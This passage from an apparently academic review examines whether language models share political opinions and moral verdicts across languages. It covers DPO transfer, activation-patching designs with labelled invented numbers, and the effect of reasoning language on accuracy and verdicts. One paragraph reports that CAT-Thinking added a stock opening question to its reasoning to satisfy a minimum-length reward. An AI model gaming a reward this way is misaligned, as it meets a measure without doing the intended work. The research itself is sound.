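Further training tests more than steering does, because the researchers do not choose a direction in advance. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used it in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* to distinguish two explanations of agreement. A model that gives the same political opinions in German and English may have one set of opinions for both languages, or two sets that happen to match. Training in English alone should change the German answers only in the first case.

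One study began with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which ask users about policies and match them with parties. The models had to agree or disagree with each statement in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Most models leaned left, and overall there was no significant difference between English and any other language. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

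The researchers then trained Phi-3.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on statements from English-language party manifestos. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that gives a model a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. They trained one version of each model to prefer left-wing positions and another to prefer right-wing ones. Each training set had 20,000 examples, with equal numbers of left- and right-wing statements, so the preferred answer was "agree" half the time and "disagree" half the time, and a model could not learn the preference simply by agreeing more often.

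The opinions shifted in all five languages. The shift to the right was stronger because the models had started on the left. After training, Phi had no significant differences between languages, and Llama had only one, on the welfare state after right-wing training. When the researchers asked for short opinionated texts instead of agreement or disagreement, the trained models' leanings differed in the expected order.

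This is the strongest evidence in this group against parallel routes, at least for political opinions in Western languages. It doesn't distinguish English-like from language-neutral judgment, because both predict that the effects of training in English will carry over to other languages. Training in German or Italian might have distinguished them, but Weeber and colleagues trained only in English. The choice of training language can matter, as it did when Zhou and colleagues trained a model on wrong moral labels in one language at a time.

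The training may also have taught the model a general instruction, such as to answer like a right-wing party, without changing the opinions it already had. If the model applies that instruction in every language, the shift would show that the languages share the instruction, but not that they shared the process behind the original answers.

### Why the political answers hardly differed

Studies of moral judgment usually find more variation across languages than studies of political opinion do. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reported significant differences between English and other languages on several moral foundations in every model it tested, and Farid and colleagues found that moral verdicts differed substantially across their six languages. Values might be less uniform across languages than political opinions, but much of the contrast probably comes from how the researchers measured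 them.

Weeber and colleagues started with 15 models and kept only the six that passed at least half of their robustness tests, which checked whether answers stayed the same when the prompt was reworded. A model that gives a different answer when an English prompt is reworded is also likely to do so when the prompt is translated. Excluding such models makes sense for a study of stable opinions, but it also removes many of the most likely sources of disagreement between languages.

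They also averaged the answers over 30 samples per prompt, then over different wordings and over all the statements on an issue. Averaging over samples removes random variation that a simple count of differing verdicts would include. Averaging over statements can also hide real differences. Suppose an issue has 40 statements, and switching from English to Italian flips eight answers from right to left and eight from left to right, all by the same amount. The average position on the issue stays the same, but the flip rate is 16/40, or 40%.

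The statistical tests had limited power on single issues, some of which had fewer than 20 statements, so they may have missed modest differences there. The statements were also short and written for voters in Europe, and many already existed in several languages. A long moral dilemma has more details that a model can misread or a translator can change.

The results of Nadeem and colleagues support the view that method matters more than whether the questions are about politics or morality. They asked about politics in the same five European languages as Weeber and colleagues, but reported noticeable differences between the languages. Weeber and colleagues had first excluded models whose opinions changed with the wording, but Nadeem and colleagues did not.

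The choice of languages probably matters too. All five languages in the study by Weeber and colleagues have plenty of training text and come largely from similar political settings. The researchers warn that results might differ for Chinese or Arabic because of differences in culture and political systems. They also think a model's opinions in languages with less training text are unlikely to differ from its opinions in English, presumably because it has learned too little in those languages to form separate ones. The low scores that Farid and colleagues reported in Hindi and Arabic seem to contradict that expectation, but the models could also have scored low because they misread dilemmas or gave unusable replies.

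## Testing whether a verdict is computed once

When a value vector works in several languages, the later layers respond to the same direction in each, but this does not show where the verdict on a particular dilemma comes from. Activation patching could test that more directly. Researchers would choose a dilemma that a model judges differently in two languages, copy the hidden state from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and check whether the second run's verdict changes to match the first's. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment for moral verdicts.

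The closest published study covers only English. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, reworded policy statements, for example by negating them or changing the word order, and asked four models to rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Gemma-3-4B was the least stable. Depending on the rewording, 3.5% to 27% of its clear verdicts either changed when the meaning hadn't or failed to change when the meaning was reversed. The researchers then copied internal states at the last token from the run on the original statement into the run on the reworded one. States from the middle and late layers did most to restore the original rating. Huang and colleagues note that a layer whose states restore the verdict may not be where the difference arises, and they leave other languages to future work.

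Kompella and Mahajan (2026) compared refusals across languages in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They found that the middle layers of one model represent harmfulness in nearly the same direction in English and five Indian languages, while the late components that produce a refusal differ more between languages.

### One dilemma, step by step

Here is a harder version of the diary question: "Asha has not answered her phone for two days. Her friend Mira reads Asha's diary without permission to find out where she is. Is this (1) wrong or (2) permissible?" Suppose a model with 32 layers gives "permissible" a probability of 88% in English and 27% in Hindi. All the numbers in this example are invented.

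Researchers would first turn each run's probabilities into a score:

s = ln(P(permissible) / P(wrong))

The English score is ln(0.88/0.12) = 2.0, and the Hindi score is ln(0.27/0.73) = −1.0. They would then run the Hindi prompt again, replace the state at its last token after layer 18 with the English state from the same layer, and let the remaining layers continue. Suppose the score rises to 1.1, which means a 75% probability of "permissible". The recovery *R* is the share of the gap between the languages that the patch closes:

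R = (patched − original) / (donor − original) = (1.1 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.70

*R* is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the Hindi run ends up with the English score. Repeating the patch at every layer gives a curve of *R* across layers.

That curve means little without other donors for comparison. Qian and Scherrer used states from other texts and average states to tell content from a general signal, and a test of verdicts needs similar controls. It also needs to separate other dilemmas by their verdict, because a state from an unrelated case that the model judged permissible might simply carry "permissible". The invented recoveries below compare four English donors for the Hindi run:

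| Layer | Same dilemma | Another dilemma, judged permissible | Another dilemma, judged wrong | Average over many dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.45 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

The most informative row is layer 14, where only the state from Mira's case has much effect. That state must contain something about the case itself, such as the worry about Asha's safety, which the remaining layers of the Hindi run turn into a more lenient verdict. By layer 24, the state from an unrelated case judged "permissible" works almost as well, so the patch mostly transfers a finished answer. The patch is guaranteed to work at layer 32, because the output step uses only the state at the last token.

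Real models may not have a stage like layer 14 in this example, but the reading-comprehension experiment by Ravisankar and colleagues suggests that some do. In that experiment, a state from the matching question often worked when states from other questions with the same correct option did not.

### Dilemmas on which the languages agree

Dilemmas that a model judges differently in different languages are convenient for patching experiments, because a successful patch changes the verdict. But they are a biased sample for explaining agreement. A model might evaluate most questions once for all languages and give different verdicts only where it misreads the text or evaluates the question separately in some languages.

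Researchers can copy a state from one language to the other using two versions of a question that get different verdicts, as long as the model judges each version the same way in both languages. For instance, it might call reading a friend's diary without permission "wrong" in English and Hindi, and reading it with permission "permissible" in both. Researchers would copy the English state for "without permission" into the Hindi run for "with permission" and see whether the verdict changes to "wrong". The verdicts need to differ because copying a state between two runs that both answer "wrong" would not visibly change anything.

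The same swap between the two Hindi versions would show how well a patch can work within one language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses such patches as an upper bound for patches between languages. If an English state changed the Hindi verdict as early and as much as a Hindi state did, changing the language would not have made the patch less effective.

The four hypotheses predict different curves for these pairs:

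| Hypothesis | Predicted curve |
|---|---|
| A. English-like judgment | English states change Hindi verdicts about as early as Hindi states do. Hindi states change English verdicts only after the layers that make them English-like. |
| B. Language-neutral judgment | The curves in both directions rise in the middle layers, together with the curve for patches within Hindi. |
| C. Parallel routes | Patches within Hindi work from the middle layers on, but English states have little effect until the late layers. |
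| D. Answering habit | Permission hardly affects the verdict, so there is almost nothing to transfer. If the habit differs between languages, a state from any dilemma works as well as one from the matching dilemma. |

Pairs on which the languages agree also help with a problem in Mira's case. Suppose the model's shared evaluation favours "permissible" in both languages, but its late Hindi layers change the answer to "wrong". Patching in an English state from the middle layers would then change nothing, just as under C. But with the two simpler diary questions, the same patch should work if the evaluation is shared, and fail in the middle layers if the routes are separate.

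### Separating the verdict from the answer

A patch could carry the digit "2" rather than the judgment "permissible". To tell which, researchers can reverse the numbering in one language, so that 2 means "permissible" in the English prompt but "wrong" in the Hindi one. Transferring the verdict then makes the Hindi run more likely to answer 1, while transferring the digit makes it more likely to answer 2. Recovery should rise while the state carries the verdict and fall below zero once it carries the digit. If recovery never rises, the experiment has found no verdict that transfers separately from the label.

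For yes-or-no answers, the equivalent is to ask "Is this wrong?" in one prompt and "Is this permissible?" in the other. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* shows how to balance such details. It asks about each dilemma in three forms, with the two actions in both orders, and repeats each prompt ten times, which gives 60 answers per dilemma. Researchers would also need prompts that the model completes with a word such as "wrong", because some models seem to form a verdict differently when they choose between options.

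When the model answers in words, an English state may also make the Hindi run answer in English. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns of a similar effect in tests of multilingual reasoning, where an intervention can raise accuracy just by moving the output into English or Chinese. Researchers should therefore report changes of language separately from changes of verdict.

Partial recovery can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues found that replacing only the output of attention or of the multilayer perceptrons in the larger models mostly pushed ratings toward neutral instead of restoring the original opinion. In Mira's case, a patch that erased the Hindi verdict and left a score of 0 would produce a recovery of (0 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.33 without transferring any judgment. When the two original scores are close, even a small random shift can look like a large recovery. The 2026 workshop submission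 *Decoded but Unused* therefore calculates recovery only for cases where the scores differ by at least 2.

Reviewers should check the translation of every dilemma used in a patching study. Li and colleagues had two native Chinese speakers review a random sample of their English and Chinese dilemmas, and the reviewers confirmed that the translation preserved the meaning and moral framing. But a patching study would select dilemmas because their verdicts differ between languages, and mistranslations are likely to be more common among those than in a random sample.

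Another safeguard is to measure how much a similar intervention changes answers unrelated to morality. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, steered Llama-3-8B on 284 pairs of phrases such as "Lying to save lives" and "Lying to save face". They counted a success only if the shift was in the expected direction and larger than 95% of the shifts on neutral prompts about topics such as the weather. The best setting succeeded on 20.1% of the pairs. This figure may be too high, because the steering was stronger than any they had used on the neutral prompts to set the threshold. At the highest strength they had used on both the pairs and the neutral prompts, the success rate was 3.5%.

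### Moral judgment or any judgment

A patch that passes these checks may still transfer something broader than a moral judgment. In a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a component could respond to the moral content, to the task of judging conduct by any standard, or just to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues designed their study of 14 models to separate these possibilities.

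They used 227 pairs of short phrases that five annotators had checked. The two versions differed morally in 80 pairs, by another norm such as prudence or manners in 107, and in how good a thing or situation was in 40. Each pair appeared with and without "morally". On an earlier set of phrases, the researchers had identified the ten attention heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral questions. They copied each head's output, one at a time, from the better version of a phrase into the worse one, and calculated how much of the total effect came from those ten.

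If the heads were specific to moral judgment, they should account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads that had seemed specifically moral therefore contributed about as much to judgments of manners or prudence as to moral ones.

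Features from sparse autoencoders were also misleading, because those that had seemed to mark moral prompts mostly responded to the word "morally". On meaningless prompts such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", they were 70 to 99% as active as on moral phrases. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its previous level.

The models represented which standard was relevant. When they had to complete "is a matter of", they favoured the annotators' category 81 to 92% of the time. But this information had little influence on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11%.

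A test between English and Hindi should therefore include questions about manners and prudence, and some prompts should leave out "morally" and its Hindi equivalent. If verdicts on rudeness transferred as well as verdicts on betrayal, the languages could still share one evaluation, but it would be of good and bad in general. Researchers should also select the layers or heads using one set of dilemmas and test them on another. Liga and colleagues show that components look more specialised than they are when tested on the examples used to select them.

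### Readable but not used

*Decoded but Unused* shows why a probe cannot replace the patching test. It uses 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each told in a sympathetic, a condemning and a neutral way. Gemma-3-4B had to say yes or no to whether the actions were justified, both as a pretrained model and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns it into an assistant. At the best layer in each version, a linear probe could tell the sympathetic tellings from the condemning ones:

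| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probe | 92% | 97% |
| Change in the yes-or-no score between tellings | +0.04 | +12.18 |

Both versions of the model represented how the story was told, but this clearly affected the answer only in the tuned version. Similarly, a probe that detects betrayal in both Hindi and English does not show that either verdict depends on what the probe detects.

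The result for the pretrained model may reflect the question format as much as the moral framing, since a model without instruction tuning may not treat the prompt as a question to answer. The pretrained models that Liga and colleagues tested did prefer the better version of an act when they only had to complete a phrase.

In the tuned model, copying a layer-20 state from a condemning telling into a sympathetic run recovered 0.885 of the gap, while the reverse patch recovered only 0.521. The paper attributes this difference to the model's tendency to condemn, which also appeared when the telling was neutral. Hypothesis A predicts a similar asymmetry between languages, with English states working better in Hindi runs than Hindi states do in English ones. But that asymmetry could also appear because the English verdicts in the sample are harsher and push the model toward its default. To control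 for this, researchers would need as many dilemmas with a harsher Hindi verdict as with a harsher English one.

Steering experiments change the output, but they test something different from patching. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used about 200 short scenarios per foundation to build a direction for each of the five moral foundations. They added these directions to the hidden states of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily the expected way as the steering became stronger. In four models, they also steered with the ten sparse-autoencoder features that best matched each direction, and the effect was at least as large as with the direction itself in 17 of 20 cases.

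This is strong evidence that the directions can influence moral answers. But steering adds the same vector whatever the question is, so it resembles the average donor more than the matching one. A vector for care might make the model more lenient toward Mira even if the model doesn't use that direction when it normally judges her. Steering with the moral directions also shifted answers outside morality, on political ideology and general values.

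Instruction tuning made all four Qwen models harder to steer and the Llama and Mistral models easier to steer. A test of whether Hindi and English verdicts share a computation should therefore use the version of a model that people consult.

Listing the moral components that are active is even weaker evidence. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons that an interpretability tool picked out on 54 moral prompts. About 5% had descriptions related to ethics, and these ranked higher on trolley problems than on other dilemmas. They stress that neither the number nor the rank of these neurons establishes how much they contribute to a verdict, which only an intervention can test.

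### What a transferred verdict would leave open

Even if patching in English states reliably changed Hindi verdicts, and Hindi states changed English ones, with all these controls in place, the model might still compute the verdicts by parallel routes. If those routes stored their verdicts in a common format, a patch would transfer a verdict from one language to the other once it had formed.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* copies states between separate models, each trained on a different language, after rotating the states to fit the receiving model. The models share no weights, so even a perfect transfer would not mean that one process had produced both states.

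Researchers could test the evaluation more directly by copying a fact instead of a verdict. They could put the deciding detail in its own sentence at the end of the dilemma, such as "Asha had given permission" or "Asha had not given permission". They would then copy the English state at the full stop into the Hindi run, in one layer and all later ones, as Dumas and colleagues did with the word "book". If the verdict changed, the Hindi run probably did its own evaluation of the English fact. The copied state might already contain an evaluation, though, so researchers should also check whether the patch changes the answer to a factual question, such as whether Asha agreed. A failed patch would be harder to interpret, because the original fact could still reach the Hindi verdict through the other words in the sentence.

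Researchers could also disable components instead of copying states, which tests what the model normally relies on. When Liga and colleagues disabled the ten heads, the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts shrank by 37 to 39% in 400 English scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, compared with only 1 to 3% when they disabled ten random heads. Researchers could find such heads with English dilemmas and disable them while the model answers in Hindi. If the Hindi verdicts degraded as much as the English ones, that would be much better evidence of a shared route than a successful patch. The languages may share only some of the heads, as Kim and colleagues found for factual questions.

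These tests suit a model that gives its verdict immediately. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the verdict can develop over hundreds of tokens, and later text may undo the effect of a patch at the end of the prompt. Researchers would have to repeat the patch as the model writes, or keep the written reasoning the same and patch just before the verdict.

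## Which language models reason in and what changing it costs

When models write out their reasoning before a verdict, many do so in English, even when the question and the final answer are in Hindi. The written reasoning may therefore show part of the shared processing that researchers look for in the hidden layers.

### English by default

Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, measured how often Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that supports 201 languages, reasons in the language of the question without being asked to. For questions in languages other than English, the average rate ranged from 0.2% on advanced mathematics to about 31% on grade-school mathematics. Larger models behave similarly. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that the models they examined almost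 always reasoned in English while answering in the user's language. These results are for open models, and closed ones may differ.

The main cause seems to be the training data. Most open collections of reasoning examples contain only English, and Mofakhami and colleagues mention one Nvidia release with questions and answers translated into five languages but the reasoning left in English. A little English training can be enough to change the language a model uses. Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, studied versions of Qwen2.5 further trained on just 1,000 English reasoning examples. The original models usually replied in the language of the question, but the retrained ones reasoned mainly in English.

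The retrained models often quoted phrases from the question and then discussed them in English. In one Japanese problem, a robe needs two rolls of blue fibre and "half of that" in white. The model quoted the Japanese phrase and reasoned in English that it meant half the amount of blue fibre. The original wording can therefore still affect the answer after the model has switched to English.

Some models also reason well in languages other than English. Takase and Honda (2026) report in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* that models do best when they reason in a language that is frequent in their training text. Qwen3-32B averaged 87.7% on grade-school mathematics in 11 languages when it reasoned in English and 86.4% in Chinese, while the Japanese model LLM-jp did best in Japanese. A model can also reason in the language of the question for some languages but not others. In *HealMed*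 (2026), a test of medical questions, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B reasoned mostly in Japanese about Japanese questions but in English about Thai ones, although this result is based on only nine Japanese and seven Thai examples of its reasoning.

### Instructions, opening phrases and training

The simplest way to change the language a model reasons in is to ask it to. Mofakhami and colleagues added "Think in the same language as the prompt" to each question, which made little difference on most tests. They also started the model's reasoning with a translation of "Here's a thinking process to solve the problem:". An opening in Hindi, for example, makes the model more likely to continue in Hindi. Users of a chat service usually can't do this because they can't edit the start of the reasoning.

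The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's results on five of the tests, averaged over languages other than English:

| Test | Reasons in the question's language: by default | With an instruction | With a translated opening | Score, default → opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 0.2% | 0.2% | 87.6% | 39.8 → 27.6 |
| Open-ended writing | 15.2% | 29.4% | 93.3% | 79.9 → 67.7 |
| Following instructions | 31.4% | 33.3% | 82.3% | 23.8 → 33.8 |
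| Practical common sense | 7.9% | 12.2% | 94.7% | 78.6 → 77.0 |
| Cultural knowledge | 12.8% | 13.5% | 91.1% | 37.0 → 37.7 |

Models also vary in which language they fall back on. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to reason in one of 11 languages about problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It did so 46% of the time, or 98% when its reasoning began with a translated opening. Without the opening, it reasoned in English about 97% of the time when prompted to use French for French questions, and mostly in Chinese when prompted to use Japanese for Japanese questions.

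Whether a model reasons in the language it is told to use can depend on how hard the problem is. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on mathematics at four levels, from school to olympiad problems. Qwen3-30B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic when told to, at any level. A smaller R1 model reasoned in Bengali in 97.9% of school-level cases but in only 1.6% at the next level. Its accuracy rose slightly on the harder problems, from 47.5% to 50.9%. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% as the share of reasoning in Swahili fell from 90% to 2%. Switching out of a language the model handles poorly probably raised accuracy more than the harder problems lowered it.

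Training changes the reasoning language more reliably. Mofakhami and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model on reasoning translated into 44 languages, along with English reasoning and ordinary multilingual questions and answers. The model then reasoned in the question's language more than 93% of the time on every test, including in languages with no reasoning examples in the training data.

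Rewarding a model for reasoning in a language may have no effect if the model is too weak in that language. In the Japanese study *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Qwen-3-8B was rewarded for reasoning in Japanese, but after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 reasoning samples contained any Japanese. A version with extensive earlier training on Japanese text switched to Japanese within a few hundred steps. The finished model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese on every test, even when the question was in English.

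### The cost in accuracy

Models are usually less accurate on hard problems when they reason in a language other than English. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the translated opening lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 25.5% to 17.0% on competition mathematics and from 40.3% to 33.4% on graduate-level science. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%, but the model had already complied 94% of the time on those problems, so the opening changed the language of very few answers.

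*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) also found that models were usually more accurate when they reasoned in English, and that the advantage was larger on graduate-level science than on school mathematics. In one model, English reasoning contained more signs of careful work, such as checking a step or abandoning a failed approach. Yong and colleagues found that forcing models to reason in languages with little training text lowered accuracy most and produced longer reasoning.

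Reasoning in English brings its own errors, because the model may mistranslate the question as it starts. Saji and colleagues used another language model to identify wrong answers that came from such mistranslations. For school mathematics, these made up 30% of the wrong answers in languages with plenty of training text and 77% in those with the least. English reasoning could still produce fewer mistakes overall, since these figures are shares of the wrong answers. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a setting in which reasoning in the local language helps. The models had to answer German questions from German documents, and in one case the English reasoning dropped the umlaut from a river's name while the German reasoning kept it.

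The gap between languages has become small in recent models. In *DeepSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested models in English and 12 Southeast Asian languages and told them to reason in the language of the question. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2% on school mathematics in English and 96.4% in the eight languages with the least training text, such as Khmer and Lao. In science, it scored 86.5% in English and 86.1% in those eight languages, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.9% and 82.6%. Models often don't follow such instructions, so some of these answers may have come from reasoning in English.

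Han and colleagues also directly compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language. Reasoning in English worked as well or better in every comparison, though for Gemini 2.5 Pro there was almost no difference on school mathematics. The English condition also used English instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning language.

The best-controlled comparison comes from Mofakhami and colleagues, who trained a second version of their multilingual model on the same data but with all the reasoning in English. Reasoning in the question's language lowered the score by at most 2 to 3 points on five of six tests, but on advanced mathematics the score fell from 18.6 to 11.1. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* cites a similar result from *ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026), which moved a model's reasoning into German, French,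 Italian and Spanish with little loss, but cautions that this may not carry over to languages less like English.

CAT-Thinking at best matched models that reasoned in English, and it did worse on several tests in Japanese. It did not do better on questions about Japanese culture either. It scored 85.8% on a test of stereotypes about Japan, against 97.9% for the model it was built from, and lost a few points on tests of everyday morality, both Japanese tests and translated American and British ones. The paper suggests that training on mathematics and code may have weakened the model's social judgment in general, so the results do not isolate the effect of reasoning in Japanese. They do count against the idea that reasoning in Japanese automatically brings Japanese cultural knowledge into an answer.

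### More varied answers and separate hidden states

When a question has no single right answer, the language a model reasons in can change the range of answers it gives. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) asked four models open-ended questions in English and had them answer in English, but used translated openings to make them reason in one of 15 languages. They sampled 15 answers per question and counted how many were meaningfully different.

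Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 different answers per question when it reasoned in English and an average of 5.4 when it reasoned in other languages. The figure was 6.2 for Hebrew but only about 4.4 for Chinese. Another language model rated the quality of the answers from non-English reasoning almost as high as that of the answers from English reasoning. The questions and answers were always in English, so the added variety must come from the reasoning.

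Xu and Zhang also averaged the hidden states over all the reasoning tokens and found that each language occupied its own region, even in the middle layers. Answers tended to be more varied in languages further from English in this space. Like the separate regions that Basirat found, these regions do not rule out shared concepts.

### A written pivot and a latent one

English can therefore be a pivot in the reasoning that a model writes (a written pivot) as well as in its hidden states (the latent pivot), and a model can have either without the other. For example, a model whose middle layers were completely neutral between languages would have no latent English pivot, but it would have a written one if it wrote "The friend has not consented, so this is a breach of trust" before answering ग़लत to the Hindi question about the diary.

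If the model also reasons in English about the Chinese question, all three verdicts come after reasoning in English, whatever its hidden layers do. Matching verdicts are then poor evidence that the model judged separately in each language. A mistake that the model tends to make when reasoning in English can also affect all three verdicts. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted the errors that a large Qwen3 model made on translated competition mathematics in 11 languages. The model reasoned in English, and most of its errors were mistakes of logic or calculation in that reasoning rather than misunderstandings of the question. In French, Russian and Thai, all of its errors were mistakes of logic or calculation.

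A model that reasons in English about the same dilemma in three languages still writes three separate texts. One may stress privacy and another friendship, and each can quote different words from the original question. The written reasoning may also have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. To check this, researchers could take a dilemma that the model judges differently in Hindi and Chinese, and insert the English reasoning from the Chinese run into the Hindi run. If the Hindi verdict changed to match the Chinese one, that would show that the written reasoning can determine the verdict.

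A model made to reason in Hindi no longer writes its reasoning in English, but it may still use English internally. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested R1 models in 11 languages, using translated openings to make them reason in the language of each question. They then cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. On school mathematics, the models often gave the right number before it had appeared in the written reasoning. In many widely used languages, they solved about a fifth of these problems with no written reasoning. Such early answers were rare on competition problems.

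The logit lens showed the correct answer rising through the layers in much the same way in every language. For languages with plenty of training text, the hidden states also stayed close to those from the English version of the same problem. In German they did so even when the model got the problem wrong, so the similarity was not due only to a shared correct answer. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of an English-centred process underlying the written reasoning. The evidence is only suggestive, because the answers were numerals that look the same in every language, and similarity to English does not show that the model depends on English.

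The reasoning a model writes can differ considerably between languages. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared step-by-step explanations by six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in seven languages. They kept only pairs of explanations in which both answers were correct, and scored how similar the steps were in content, from 0 for unrelated sentences to 1 for translations of each other. The averages were 0.50 to 0.63, and the order of the steps often differed too. Explanations of two English paraphrases of a question were more alike than explanations in English and another language. So when a model reasons in Hindi, what it writes is not just a translation of the explanation it would have given in English.

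Sun and colleagues make no claim about the computation behind these explanations, and some of what a model writes may come from quirks of its training. On four tests, CAT-Thinking began its reasoning 85% of the time with a question such as "Am I permitted to solve this problem?" The Japanese study attributes this to a reward that required a minimum length, which the extra sentence helped the model reach. Such a habit could make a model's reasoning about two questions look alike even if it reached the answers in different ways.

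## How the reasoning language changes moral verdicts

A model's verdict on the same dilemma can change with the language in which it writes its reasoning. Ordinary comparisons between English and Chinese can't isolate this effect because they usually change the language of the question and the language of the reasoning together. Li and colleagues varied the question language and the reasoning language separately.

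One of their examples is the dilemma mentioned earlier, in which a model condemned wealthy parents in English, but not in Chinese, for demanding a paternity test from their son's pregnant girlfriend. When the researchers had the model read the story in one language and reason in the other, its verdict depended on the language it reasoned in. The model sided with the parents when it read the story in English and reasoned in Chinese, and condemned them when it read the story in Chinese and reasoned in English.

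### Four combinations of languages

The researchers used two sets of stories, AITA and CMoral. AITA has 847 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they acted wrongly. CMoral has 1,048 scenarios from the Chinese benchmark CMoralEval, which the researchers rewrote as first-person posts in the same style. Language models translated each set into the other language. Each tested model had to answer "Y" if the narrator had acted wrongly (a harsh verdict) and "N" if not.

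Nine models, all from 2025, completed the four combinations: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Ernie 4.5, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano and GPT-OSS-20B. Four others took only the all-English and all-Chinese versions. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

Let H(story, reasoning) be the percentage of harsh verdicts for a given pair of languages. Each effect is the average size of the change when one language switches and the other stays fixed:

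reasoning effect = ½ × ( |H(EN, ZH) − H(EN, EN)| + |H(ZH, ZH) − H(ZH, EN)| )

input effect = ½ × ( |H(ZH, EN) − H(EN, EN)| + |H(ZH, ZH) − H(EN, ZH)| )

Ernie, a Chinese model, had the largest reasoning effect. These are its rates of harsh verdicts on AITA:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

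The reasoning effect is (21.2 + 26.5)/2, or about 24 points, and the input effect is (2.5 + 2.8)/2, or about 3 points. Averaged over the nine models, the reasoning effect was 7.16 points on AITA and the input effect 3.46. On CMoral they were 6.88 and 3.34. Models were usually more lenient when told to reason in Chinese, giving fewer harsh verdicts in 30 of 36 comparisons in the published rates (nine models, two sets of stories and two story languages).

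The two-to-one ratio is uncertain because the rates listed for each model do not reproduce the reported averages. Applying the same formulas to those rates gives about 11.3 and 7.2 points on AITA, and 6.2 and 2.0 on CMoral. Grok's AITA figures are especially doubtful. Its rate of harsh verdicts on the English stories rises from 34.4% to 53.6% when it has to reason in Chinese, but the paper also reports that changing the reasoning language flipped only 12% of its verdicts. A rise of 19.2 points on the same stories would require at least 19.2% of verdicts to flip. The researchers excluded unusable replies, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The reasoning effect is larger in both the reported and the recalculated averages.

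Translation does not seem to explain the result either. The translating models were told to adapt the stories culturally where appropriate, and one Chinese version replaced YouTube with the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, so the input effect may include a change of setting as well as of language. Li and colleagues repeated the AITA experiment with eight models and Chinese stories from Google Translate, and found a reasoning effect of 7.79 points and an input effect of 3.35. Much of the difference came from Ernie, without which the averages would be 4.9 and 2.9.

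### Average shifts and individual verdicts

The two languages look much more alike in their effects if one counts how many individual verdicts flip:

| Measure | Stories | Input language changes | Reasoning language changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the rate of harsh verdicts | AITA | 3.46 points | 7.16 points |
| Shift in the rate of harsh verdicts | CMoral | 3.34 points | 6.88 points |
| Verdicts that flip, average of nine models | AITA | 18.3% | 17.8% |
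| Verdicts that flip, average of nine models | CMoral | 16.1% | 13.1% |

In four models, changing the input language flipped clearly more verdicts on CMoral than changing the reasoning language did (17.1% versus 10.1% in Claude, for example).

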